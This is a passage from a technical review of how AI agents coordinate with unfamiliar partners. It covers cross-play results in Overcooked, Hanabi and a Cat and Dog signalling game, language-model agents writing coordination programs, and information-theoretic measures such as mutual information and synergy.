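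The remaining gaps in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit could come from clashing conventions or from situations missing from the saved states. Counter Circuit is a larger kitchen, with more situations to cover. Besides adding practice, the method may have pushed the agents towards similar habits, because all ten drew on a pool of states that they had all helped to create.

Gessler and colleagues then built OvercookedV2, where practice alone shouldn't be enough. Agents see only what is near them, and the game picks recipes at random. In two of its six new kitchens, one cook knows the recipe and can give up points to reveal it to the other, much as Alice can remove the wall. In two others, the cooks learn only after a delivery whether it was right, so they have to work out a code as they play. In the last two, the cook who knows the recipe can show it only by putting ingredients in the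 pot.

Adding starting states left the gap almost unchanged or slightly larger in three of these kitchens. In the simpler demonstration kitchen, the gap fell from 138 to 54, so even there much of it came from a lack of practice. In one of the code-forming kitchens, it fell from 220 to 142, but mainly because self-play got worse, while cross-play improved by only 18 points.

An agent can also have a small gap because it does badly with everyone. Fictitious co-play, for example, trains an agent with a population of self-play agents and their earlier, less skilled versions. In the simpler demonstration kitchen, agents trained this way had a gap of about 25, compared with 138 for ordinary self-play agents, but they scored only 1 with new partners, while the self-play agents scored 36.

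### Language models as strangers

A language model can play a game from a written description, without practice. Hayler and colleagues tested two ways of having language models play nine small games. A text agent reads the rules and the current situation, then names an action. A code agent reads the rules and writes a program that plays every role, so researchers can swap halves between two programs just as they swap trained agents. The games include a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, a tunnel in which two agents must get past each other, and a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. In the instructions, the researchers explained cross-play and told the agents to aim for a high cross-play score.

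Alice can earn a safe 5 in Cat and Dog by removing the wall. The code agents mostly preferred to signal:

| Model that wrote the program | Self-play | With another program by the same model | With other models' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |

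Gemini's programs all used the same code, so Gemini would have received full marks if it had been tested only with itself. Claude's programs often used opposite codes. The same-model scores are rough because each is based on three pairs of programs.

The code agents often tried to find a code that others would find too. Some matched "on" with cat because "cat" comes before "dog" in the alphabet. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, which matched "off" with cat. Alphabetical order also depends on the language. In German, *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

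Text agents from different companies also averaged well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro turned on the light for a cat, but GPT-5.2 took the light to mean a dog. Each treated its own reading as the natural one. Grok 4.1 Fast turned on the light whichever pet it saw, so Bob could not tell from the light which pet it was. Even when paired with a copy of itself, Grok earned 0 or less in 53 percent of games.

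Rewording the game without changing its payoffs changed how the models played. When Hayler and colleagues renamed "light on" and "light off" as a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the wall more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B removed it less often. A German translation made Qwen3-14B more likely to end the game at once. The researchers also told the models that their partner was an identical copy, which could have helped if copies always chose the same code. Instead, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in only about 5 percent of cases, down from about 75 percent, and turned on the light for both pets.

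More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini's score fell from 3.2 with low reasoning effort to 0.9 with high effort, because it more often imagined that it shared a convention with its partner. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort but did so 74 percent of the time at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose only from 6 to 11 percent. The small Qwen3-14B found the safe policy under the original wording, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not.

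### A shared statement of principles

Hayler and colleagues also gave all the agents a short written statement about how to coordinate. It told them to avoid any signal they could swap for an equally good one, and any division of roles they could just as well reverse. In a test with four models as text agents, the 12 pairings of different models averaged about 2.9 without the statement and exactly 5 with it. Worked examples from other games brought the average to about 4.8, but individual pairings, which played only five games each, ranged from −1 to 7.

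The statement may not have made the agents better at coordinating. Among the code agents in Cat and Dog, the average cross-play score between models rose from −0.5 to 4.5, but the self-play score fell from 9.8 to 5.5. The agents had become more cautious, which was the right choice in this game.

The same caution lowered scores in other settings. In the ten-round version, removing the wall every time earns 50. Two players can do better by risking one guess, which earns 0 on average, and learning the code from the result. If Bob then follows Alice's code, they earn 10 in each of the other nine rounds, for an expected total of 90. Text agents using Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 96 with copies of themselves before they were given the statement and 50 afterwards. Those using GPT-5.2 fell from 83 to 50. In another game, nearly all the code agents had found the same alphabetical convention, and their average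 cross-play score was 9.5 out of 10. It fell to 7.1 with the statement, which discouraged the convention because it was arbitrary, even though the agents already shared it.

There is some evidence that the statement helps more generally. It reduced the rate of serious failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. A shorter statement, developed by an automatic search on two games, also helped Grok in other games. But two agents that have both read a statement have agreed on something in advance, so their task is different from meeting a partner with no agreement at all. It is still a legitimate task, because the rule that Treutlein and colleagues proposed, under which designers may share general ideas but not details, would probably allow "avoid arbitrary codes" and forbid "on means cat".

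Giving the statement to only one agent could separate the two effects. An informed Alice removes the wall and earns 5 with any Bob who can name a pet in front of him. An informed Bob who sees only a lamp should decline to guess, which earns 0.5. Averaging the two cases gives a cross-play score of (5 + 0.5)/2 = 2.75, compared with 5 when both agents have the statement and an average of 0 when neither does and both use random codes. On these assumptions, just over half of the gain would remain with a partner who had never seen the statement.

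### When the agents can test their own programs

Hayler and colleagues' code agents wrote each program in one attempt. Chirra and colleagues gave newer models the tools to run their programs, watch each one play with a copy of itself, and revise the code. During this process, the programs never played with programs from other runs. The table compares average cross-play scores in the OvercookedV2 kitchens.

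| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play training | Added starting states | Programs by GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid reveal, simple | −55 | −17 | 137 |
| Paid reveal, ring | −12 | −16 | 150 |
| Code-forming, simple | −81 | −55 | 155 |
| Code-forming, wide | −30 | −12 | 177 |
| Demonstration, simple | 36 | 112 | 191 |
| Demonstration, wide | 40 | 60 | 211 |

GPT-6 Astra's gap was 7 points or less in five of the six kitchens and 37 points in the wide code-forming kitchen. Its programs could form conventions during play, which Hayler and colleagues had discouraged in their statement. The poor results in Cat and Dog therefore don't show a lasting limit of language models. But the two studies used different models, games and procedures, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from testing and revising.

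One concern is that the models' training data included text about the benchmark. However, GPT-6 Astra named none of the six kitchens correctly when Chirra and colleagues asked it to, and the coding agents also did well in newly designed kitchens. Another concern is that two runs of one model aren't really unfamiliar partners, as Gemini's results in Cat and Dog show. The agents were also compatible across model families, which is stronger evidence that they can coordinate with partners they have not met.

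### The partners are part of the measurement

An agent's score with unfamiliar partners is an average over the particular partners used in the test, and changing the mix of partners can reverse a ranking of agents. One example comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other a limited number of hints. The best score is 25, and a team that makes three mistakes gets 0. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) reports an experiment in which 56 people each played anonymously with a human expert and with two AI agents. One of the agents, BR-BC, was trained to play well with a model that imitates human moves.

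| Who they played with | 17 beginners | 23 intermediate players | 14 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 9.12 | 14.57 | 23.14 |
| BR-BC | 14.82 | 19.48 | 16.93 |

In a test that uses only beginners and experts as partners, the ranking depends on the share of experts. The human expert averages 9.12 points with beginners and 23.14 with experts, while BR-BC averages 14.82 and 16.93. If 20 percent of the partners are experts, BR-BC leads by 15.2 to 11.9. If 80 percent are experts, the human expert leads by 20.3 to 16.5. The ranking changes at about 48 percent. The standard errors are mostly above 2 points, so the exact crossing point is uncertain, but the human expert's advantage with other experts is fairly clear.

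The reversal makes sense because expert players have settled on a few well-known sets of conventions and can quickly recognise them in each other. These conventions help much less with beginners, who don't know them. BR-BC, by contrast, learned from about 240,000 games on a general gaming site with few experts. Neither average is the single correct score, so a tester has to decide whom the agent is supposed to play with.

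The highest score an agent could reach also differs between partners. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore divides an agent's score with a partner by the score of a specialist, an agent trained for that partner. If the specialists earn 50 with a weak partner and 200 with a strong one, an agent that earns 40 and 120 gets 0.8 and 0.6. This stops strong partners from dominating the average, but the result depends on how well the specialists were trained.

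### Where to find strangers

Independent runs of one training method are the easiest way to get new partners. They represent the situation Hu and colleagues had in mind, in which separate designers all use the same method to prepare their agents for strangers. Real designers would also write their own code. Wolski and colleagues imitated this by varying details of the training program for other-play, the method that discourages arbitrary choices. In the card game Yokai, partners from the same version averaged 4.89 and partners from different versions averaged 4.85, so separate runs were a good substitute for separate versions. However, this test covered only one method in one game, and one team chose all the variations.

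Pairing agents from separate runs of the same method shows little about how they would do with partners trained differently. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* (2025) therefore also pairs each agent with 40 partners from four ordinary self-play methods. This test has its own bias, because a policy that is ideal among agents that reason the same way, such as picking the 0.9 lever, can earn nothing with self-play agents.

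A broader approach is to train a varied population of partners. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including saving agents at different stages of training, rewarding a population for varied behaviour, and adding random rewards that give each agent its own preferences. However, the test partners won't be very unfamiliar to an agent that trained with partners produced in the same way.

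The same response can be best for partners that behave differently. Wang and colleagues train partners with extra rewards for particular events, then choose a set whose best responses differ. They represent each best response as a list of event counts from play, and measure variety by the determinant of the matrix of similarities between these lists. For two lists scaled to length one, with similarity c, the determinant is 1 − c². It is 0 if the two best responses are the same and 1 if they share no counted events.

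They then ranked five training methods by their results with people in two Overcooked kitchens, and checked whether testing with other partners produced the same ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' varied partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Models that imitate people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

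In Counter Circuit, the COLE method ranked fourth when paired with people and first when paired with self-play agents. These correlations are imprecise because they come from only five methods and two kitchens, but they are a reason not to assume that any easily produced set of partners will do. Chirra and colleagues point out that a population can be varied and new to an agent without resembling the partners it will actually meet.

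Scripted partners follow written rules. Tests with them are easy to repeat and inspect, and unexpected failures are easier to trace. But they mostly test whether an agent can work with those particular rules. In Hanabi, Chirra and colleagues gave coding agents a written set of human conventions and paired them with a community-built bot that follows it. The coding agents did better with this bot than earlier methods did, but the best earlier methods did better when agents were paired with separate runs of the same method. *PopGen* (2026) also represents partners as programs, so running many of them takes little compute. It uses these partners to train an agent, with more practice on the ones the agent does poorly with.

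Models that imitate people are a compromise between scripted partners and human players. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained Hanabi partners on more than 147,000 human games. Models trained only by imitation failed in situations missing from the data, and they scored zero in 71 percent of three-player games among themselves. Further training by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitated moves, cut this to 0.3 percent.

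Dizdarević and colleagues keep these partners on a server and allow each registered entry 1,000 games, to stop developers from tuning agents to them. In two-player games, off-belief learning led the original ranking with a mean score of 21.0, although it uses no human data. Fictitious co-play and other-play had nearly equal means, 14.0 and 13.9, but their medians were 16 and 19. Other-play usually did better but had more very low scores, so even with the same partners the ranking can depend on whether one uses the mean or the median.

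The imitation partners picked the same move as the human player 63 percent of the time in two-player games, and they gave hints about as often as people do. Dizdarević and colleagues say that only games with real people can conclusively validate the partners. All the human games came from one website whose players use the same family of conventions, so the partners represent that community better than they represent Hanabi players in general.

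Real people are the best partners for testing an agent that will work with people, but they are expensive and groups differ. In the 2022 Hanabi study, experts played 224 more games with the two AI agents. BR-BC averaged 21.2 and the other agent 22.2, but even with that many games, the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.097). *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* notes that researchers rarely check whether cross-play rankings match those from play with people. Its planned study will have 100 participants play alone and with four types of agent, then compare the resulting ranking with the one from simulated partners.

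## Measuring dependence between agents' actions

Cross-play tests need several teams and a way to score them. A less demanding approach is to calculate from a single team's records how strongly its members' actions depend on each other. This requires no solo baseline or reward. However, actions can depend on each other for reasons other than coordination, and agents can coordinate without any dependence appearing in the records.

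### Mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Mutual information, the drop in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another, follows from entropy:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ].

Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026) point out in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* that it detects any kind of relationship, while ordinary correlation mainly detects straight-line ones.

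Suppose the two friends who want to meet at Luigi's or Fabio's both watch the same coin toss on television, and each goes to Luigi's on heads and Fabio's on tails. They are both at Luigi's half the time and both at Fabio's half the time, whereas independent choices would produce each outcome a quarter of the time. The mutual information between their choices is 2 × ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit. Knowing A's choice is enough to know B's, but neither friend responds to the other, so A would choose the same way even if B's television broke.

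Now suppose both friends always go to Luigi's. They meet every night, but the mutual information is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ 1) = 0. B's choice is already certain, so learning A's can't reduce any uncertainty about it. The mutual information is also zero for agents that follow a fixed script, however well they learned to coordinate their parts in training.

Mutual information also doesn't show whether dependence is useful. If B reads the televised coin the opposite way from A, they never meet, but the mutual information between their choices is still 1 bit.

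Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y when Z is already known. If Z is the televised coin, it is 0 bits for the friends' choices, because once the coin's result is known, knowing A's choice doesn't help predict B's. A researcher can therefore remove the effect of a common cause only if they have recorded it.

### Three measures for trained agents

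*Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026), which is separate from the ALEM study, uses conditional mutual information to examine trained teams. Let Aᵢ and Aⱼ be the actions of agents i and j at the current step, Oᵢ and Oⱼ what they see at that step, and τᵢ and τⱼ everything they saw and did before it.

| Measure | Formula | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
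| Action coupling | I(Aᵢ; Aⱼ ∣ Oᵢ, Oⱼ) | How far simultaneous actions match or complement each other beyond what both agents' current observations explain |
| Private information flow | I(τᵢ, Oᵢ; Aⱼ ∣ τⱼ, Oⱼ) | What i's information adds to j's own information in predicting j's action |
| Directed action information | Average over steps of I(τᵢ; Aⱼ ∣ τⱼ) | What i's past adds to j's past in predicting j's action |

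They divide each measure by the uncertainty that remains about j's action, which puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

The game Cat and Dog shows how the measures differ. Suppose Alice sees the pet, Bob sees only her lamp, and they share a code. Before Bob sees the lamp, Alice's past is enough to predict his guess exactly, while his own past doesn't help. Directed action information is therefore 1 bit at Bob's step. Private information flow is 0 because it also takes into account Bob's current observation, the lamp, which determines his guess. Action coupling is 0 because Alice and Bob never choose at the same time. If they used opposite codes, they would lose 10 instead of earning 10, but all three measures would stay the same.

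### Which measures must be zero

Private information flow is always zero if each agent acts only on its own full history and makes any random choices independently. Under those conditions, j's policy determines the probability of each action from τⱼ and Oⱼ alone. Adding i's history can't change that probability:

p(Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ, τᵢ, Oᵢ) = p(Aⱼ | τⱼ, Oⱼ).

This holds however closely the agents work together, because anything j learned from i had to pass through j's observations. A truly positive value would mean that j's action depends on something outside its recorded history, such as an unlogged message or a source of random numbers it shares with i. The measure could therefore help detect hidden channels, but it can't measure ordinary coordination.

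Action coupling is guaranteed to be zero only if the agents have no memory and act on their current observations alone. Two agents with memory could see the same coin flip, wait a step, and then both act on the result. Their current observations would no longer show the flip, so their action coupling would be 1 bit even though neither agent responds to the other.

Directed action information can be positive because one agent responds to another, as Bob does, but it can also be positive when neither agent responds to the other. If a fire alarm reaches A one step before B, and both leave when they hear it, A's earlier exit helps predict B's. In their decision rule, Tessera and colleagues describe a positive result as evidence of genuine causal influence, but elsewhere in the paper they say that the measures capture statistical dependence and not causation. The alarm example supports the more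 cautious statement.

In practice, they reported private information flow above its comparison level in 26 of 37 scenarios. They could not use full histories, so they used internal memory for agents that had it and a short window of past steps for agents that did not. The true value should still be zero with these substitutes, because an agent's memory and current observation together determine its action probabilities, and for an agent without memory the current observation is enough. The substitution therefore doesn't explain the positive values, which most likely come from the estimation method.

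Another of their measures supports this explanation. History use, I(H; A | O), measures how much an agent's history H helps predict its action A when its current observation O is already known. It must be zero for an agent without memory, but in a task where each agent controls part of a simulated ant's body, the estimates for such agents were 0.46 and 0.31 under two training methods. The estimates for agents with memory were 0.02 and 0.01.

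An agent's current observation strongly predicts its action, and its recent observations usually resemble the current one. If the estimate doesn't fully account for the current observation, the earlier ones seem to add information about the action. A teammate's observations can seem informative for the same reason.

Tessera and colleagues corrected for estimation error by shuffling each agent's actions within an episode, recalculating the measures, and counting a result only if it exceeded the shuffled average. This removes the apparent dependence that an estimator produces from pure noise. But shuffling also breaks the link between an agent's action and its own observation, so it can't correct an estimate that only partly accounts for that link. A closer comparison would redraw each action from the agent's own policy, given what the agent had seen. If the original estimate was no higher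 than the redrawn ones, there would be no evidence of extra information from the teammate.

### An audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera and colleagues applied these measures to agents from two standard training methods, with and without memory, in seven sets of benchmark scenarios. MPE consists of small movement and signalling tasks, SMAX is a faster version of the StarCraft benchmarks, and MaBrax divides control of a simulated robot's body among several agents. The table shows how many scenarios passed each test.

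| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory raised the score | Private information flow | Action coupling | Directed action information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, randomised maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
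| **Total** | **37** | **16** | **26** | **24** | **30** |

Agents needed memory to score high in only 16 scenarios, or 43 percent. In the rest, agents with memory did not score significantly better than agents without it. This result comes from comparing scores, so it doesn't depend on estimates of information. It is good evidence that, under standard training, agents can do about as well on many of these benchmarks without inferring hidden facts from earlier events.

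But the result describes the policies that these methods learned, not what the tasks require. In Hanabi, a player who remembers earlier hints has an obvious advantage, yet memory made no significant difference. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to both training methods failing to use memory well there. In one OvercookedV2 kitchen, agents with memory scored about 61 points less than those without it, which looks more like a training problem than a property of the task. The researchers warn that stronger or weaker methods could give different results on the same scenario.

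The counts for the information measures are weaker evidence. A scenario passed if any agent exceeded the shuffled average under any of up to four combinations of training method and memory. If there were no dependence, and each of four independent combinations had an even chance of exceeding its average, a scenario would pass with probability 1 − (½)⁴, or about 94 percent. The real estimates don't behave this simply, since 13 scenarios failed the coupling test, but the rule makes it easy for a scenario to pass. Requiring a result to exceed 95 percent of the shuffled values would be stricter. Some effects are also tiny. All five original Overcooked kitchens passed the coupling test with values of only 0.01 to 0.02.

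Even so, the measures sometimes vary as expected. In one MPE task, a speaker that can't move sees the goal and has to guide a listener over a narrow message channel. Directed action information was above 0.15 in this task, higher than in the other two MPE tasks. It was low in a task where a richer channel made the goal information available at every step. This is probably the most useful of the three measures for comparing tasks under the same training method.

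### Information that only the pair provides

The measures so far relate one agent to another. Two agents' actions together can also provide information about the team's result, even if neither action is informative alone.

Suppose the two friends toss separate coins to choose a restaurant. If we know only that A went to Luigi's, the chance that they meet is still one half, and the same is true if we know only B's choice. If we know both choices, we know whether they meet. So I(A; meeting) = 0 and I(B; meeting) = 0, but I(A, B; meeting) = 1 bit. They fail to meet when exactly one of them goes to Luigi's, which is the exclusive-or of their choices. Information that two sources provide only together is called synergy, which in this sense does not imply a gain in performance.

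Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, introduced partial information decomposition to separate synergy from other kinds of information. For two sources X₁ and X₂ and a target Y, the method divides the total into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundancy + unique₁ + unique₂ + synergy.

Redundant information is available from either source alone, and unique information is available from only one of them. In an example from Liardi and colleagues, two copies of a plain message are redundant, while an encrypted message and a separate letter explaining how to decrypt it are synergistic.

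Synergy doesn't measure how well the friends coordinate:

| How the friends choose | How often they meet | Information shared by their choices | Synergy about meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always go to Luigi's | Always | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Same coin, read the same way | Always | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Same coin, read in opposite ways | Never | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Separate coins | Half of the time | 0 bits | 1 bit |

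Only the pair whose members don't try to coordinate has synergy. When a pair always meets or never meets, the result is certain, so there is no information about it to decompose.

Measures that compare agents two at a time can miss synergy entirely. Suppose a third friend goes to Luigi's only on nights when the two coin-tossers meet. No two friends' choices share any information, yet you can work out any friend's choice from the other two. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) lists this as a limitation of its method, which looks for groups of agents by calculating mutual information between pairs of internal representations.

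### There is no agreed way to calculate the parts

Ordinary mutual information gives three equations for the four parts. Redundancy and unique₁ must add up to I(X₁; Y), redundancy and unique₂ must add up to I(X₂; Y), and all four parts must add up to the total. Researchers must therefore define one part, usually redundancy, before they can calculate the others. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches and find no consensus.

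The choice can create synergy where there seems to be none. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and the target is a list of both results. Each coin provides 1 bit about the list, and together they provide 2. Williams and Beer define redundancy as the least information that either source provides about each outcome, averaged over outcomes. Since each coin provides 1 bit about every possible list, the redundancy is 1 bit. That leaves no unique information and 2 − 1 = 1 bit of synergy, though we would naturally expect two unrelated coins to provide 1 unique bit each and no synergy.

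A better definition can't resolve all of the disagreement. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) proves that no decomposition can have all three of these basic properties of ordinary information: the parts are non-negative, they stay the same when someone relabels the outcomes, and they obey the chain rule. Under the chain rule, information about a two-variable target equals information about one variable plus information about the other given the first.

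The problem gets worse with larger teams, because three sources have 18 parts and only 7 equations, and five sources have 7,579 parts and 31 equations. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) shows that with three or more sources, two systems can match on every part and still differ in total information. *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) found that one appealing decomposition for two sources doesn't extend to the general framework. Even with two sources, *Shared Information* (2012) reports difficulty assigning plausible values to all the parts in a simple exclusive-or example.

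### Riedl's guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applied this kind of decomposition to groups of ten language-model agents. Each agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group succeeds if the ten guesses add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, see each other's guesses or learn the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

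Agents that all behave alike usually fail. Suppose ten agents' guesses must add up to 137. If everyone guesses 13, the total is 130, and if everyone guesses 14, it is 140, so the group can alternate between those totals forever. It succeeds if three agents guess 13 and seven guess 14, but nobody can tell them who should guess which number.

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt kept the personas and told agents to consider what others might guess and adjust to complement them. Success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts.

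The main measure of synergy takes two agents' current guesses as sources and their next pair of guesses as the target. Riedl classified each guess as high or low relative to an equal share of the hidden number, to limit the number of categories. This measure has the same problem as in the two-coin example. Suppose two agents start independently and each alternates between high and low. Each agent's current guess then determines its own next guess. The Williams–Beer definition, which Riedl uses in the main analysis, gives 1 bit of synergy even though the agents never affect each other.

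Comparing the result with shuffled data can correct for this false synergy, depending on how the data are shuffled. Moving one agent's whole record forwards or backwards in time preserves its alternating pattern, so the false synergy also appears in the shuffled data and subtraction removes it. Rearranging blocks of rounds breaks up the pattern, so some false synergy can remain after subtraction. Riedl's main text describes time shifts, but the appendix describes shuffling blocks. In a separate test, Riedl swapped guesses among agents within each round, which keeps the group's total but breaks any link between an agent and a stable role.

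A second measure takes how well the group's current error predicts its next error, and subtracts the information that each agent provides separately:

I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁).

V is the group's error and Xₖ is agent k's guess. A positive result suggests synergy, meaning that the group as a whole carries information that the agents don't carry individually. But a negative result doesn't rule out synergy, because the formula subtracts shared information once for every agent. If the group's error and each of the ten guesses provide the same 1 bit about the next error, the result is 1 − 10 = −9.

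On this second measure, only about 3.5 percent of groups individually had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the 5 percent expected by chance. A test that pooled all the groups was still highly significant, so the evidence must come from small shifts across many groups or extreme results in a few.

### Short records and shifting baselines

Estimates of mutual information tend to be too high when records are short. Suppose two friends each choose between two restaurants by tossing separate fair coins, and the record covers two nights. With probability ¼, both change restaurants on the second night, and the estimate is 1 bit. Otherwise at least one of them makes the same choice twice, and the estimate is 0. The average estimate is therefore ¼ bit, while the true value is 0.

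For two independent variables with a and b categories and N observations, the average error is roughly

(a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

In Riedl's game, two agents together have four possible current states and four possible next states. Ten rounds contain nine transitions, so the current states of unrelated agents would appear to provide about (3 × 3)/(2 × 9 × 0.693) = 0.72 bits of information about their next guesses, out of a possible 2. The approximation is crude for so few observations, but it shows that the error can be large. Some of this error can end up in the synergy estimate.

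Riedl took several precautions, including adding half an observation to every category, using a standard correction for short records, and subtracting the median result from shuffled data. Several findings survived these checks. The comparison between prompts was less stable. With guesses sorted into high and low, 37 percent of plain groups and 44 percent of persona groups individually showed significant pairwise synergy, compared with 18 percent of groups told to think about others. Sorting guesses into three levels gave these p-values, where a small value is evidence of synergy:

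| Behaviour removed before testing | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent's straight-line trend | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| The behaviour of a simple binary-search program | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |

Changing the baseline reverses the conclusion. Riedl prefers the second row because it removes patterns that agents could produce by following the feedback separately, and attributes the 0.991 to sparse data. This argument is reasonable, but the claim that the third prompt produced a special kind of synergy depends heavily on it.

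The evidence that the third prompt made groups more predictable is stronger. Riedl measured how much information three agents' guesses together gave about the group's next error. After correction, the amount was indistinguishable from zero in the plain and persona conditions and clearly positive in the third. The three agents' guesses gave little more information than those of the best two, which suggests that the groups became predictable through alignment between agents rather than complex three-way patterns.

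### Synergy, redundancy and success

These measures are hard to link to success because a group stops playing when it succeeds. Unsuccessful groups produce longer records and have more time to develop patterns, so synergy could appear to cause failure. Riedl therefore measured synergy and redundancy over only the first ten rounds. About 23 percent of groups finished too early to measure, and the analysis gave extra weight to measured groups with similarly difficult tasks.

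Synergy and redundancy predicted success only in combination, with an interaction coefficient of 0.24 (p = 0.014). Since e^0.24 is about 1.27, each one-unit rise in redundancy multiplied the odds ratio associated with synergy by about 1.27. Riedl argues that a group needs redundancy to work towards the same target and synergy to make different contributions. This fits the example of three agents guessing 13 and seven guessing 14. But the evidence is one interaction in one game, and the experiment did not vary synergy or redundancy directly. Riedl also estimated the third prompt's effect on success through increased synergy at 0.034, with an interval that just reached zero (p = 0.053).

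Tests with other models also show that dependence doesn't always accompany success. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B succeeded only 5.5 to 14 percent of the time, yet the pooled test found that three agents' guesses helped predict the group's next error. The same test found no such evidence for groups of Qwen3, which succeeded 51 to 71 percent of the time. The Llama groups mostly swung between too high and too low, which made their errors predictable.

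### Should claims of emergence rest on synergy?

People often call a team's behaviour emergent when the team seems to be more than the sum of its parts. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that such claims are too vague to compare or dispute. Some researchers mean that a team outperforms its members, others that its members interact, and others that a pattern has no single location. Under the single criterion that Riedl and Rosas propose, behaviour is emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task.

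Riedl and Rosas respond to several objections, including that simpler measures need less data and work well enough. They agree that researchers should keep using these measures, but argue that the vocabulary of redundancy and synergy clarifies what each one captures. They make a similar case about O-information, a single number for the balance between synergy and redundancy, which they accept as a practical summary. Another objection is that parts of a neural network, teams of agents and people working with AI are too different to share one theory. They reply that this is an empirical question and offer predictions that connect the three.

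Their case for a common vocabulary is persuasive. Their claim that the criterion is precise and falsifiable is harder to accept, because they also say the theory doesn't determine the parts, the target, the timescale or the definition of redundancy. Two researchers could choose differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same team, as happened with the two baselines in the guessing game. Reporting results under several choices, as they recommend, would show such disagreements but not settle them.

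Agents can also satisfy the criterion without coordinating. The friends who toss separate coins do, because their choices carry 1 bit of synergy about whether they meet. The friends who always go to Luigi's fail it, even though they always meet. These cases don't refute Riedl and Rosas, who say only that emergence requires synergy, but a developer who used synergy to score teamwork would wrongly rank the coin-tossers higher.

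### Convergent cross mapping

An earlier proposal uses convergent cross mapping, a method from ecology for studying whether one changing quantity, such as the size of an animal population, influences another. To test whether agent A influences agent B, the method represents each moment in B's record by B's last few actions. It then finds earlier moments with similar sequences and uses what A did at those moments to estimate what A is doing now. If A influences B, B's behaviour should contain traces of A's, so B's record should help to estimate A's actions. The estimates should improve as the record gets longer, which is why the method is called "convergent".

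*Coordination-driven learning in multi-agent problem spaces* (Barton, Waytowich and Asher, 2018) proposed using the accuracy of this reconstruction as a measure of coordination that doesn't depend on performance. It also suggested rewarding agents for it during training. In the planned experiment, three predators would chase one prey while the researchers varied the target level of influence. They expected agents to ignore their partners if the target was too low, and to react to each other constantly and neglect the hunt if it was too high.

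Barton and colleagues also reported that in earlier work, trained agents had scored almost the same on this measure as agents programmed to act independently. They concluded that coordination could not always explain why some training methods performed better. The agents may instead have coordinated in ways the measure doesn't detect, such as by taking fixed roles. A dependence measure has also failed in a predator–prey test, so a low score is weak evidence that agents aren't coordinating. High scores can mislead too, because when two agents closely follow the same outside signal, each one's behaviour can help to reconstruct the other's even if they don't interact.

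### Testing whether the dependence is useful

Records of behaviour can be good evidence that one agent responds to another if the agents' actions vary, the researcher has accounted for common causes, and the estimated dependence exceeds a suitable baseline. But they can't show whether the response helps. To test that, researchers need to break the link between the agents and measure how the score changes.

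In Cat and Dog, a researcher could replace each of Alice's lamp signals with one from another game chosen at random. Bob would then guess correctly half the time. The average score would drop from 10 to 0 for a pair with a working code and rise from −10 to 0 for a pair with opposite codes. Directed action information was 1 bit for both pairs before the change, but the change in score shows that the dependence helped the first pair and hurt the second.

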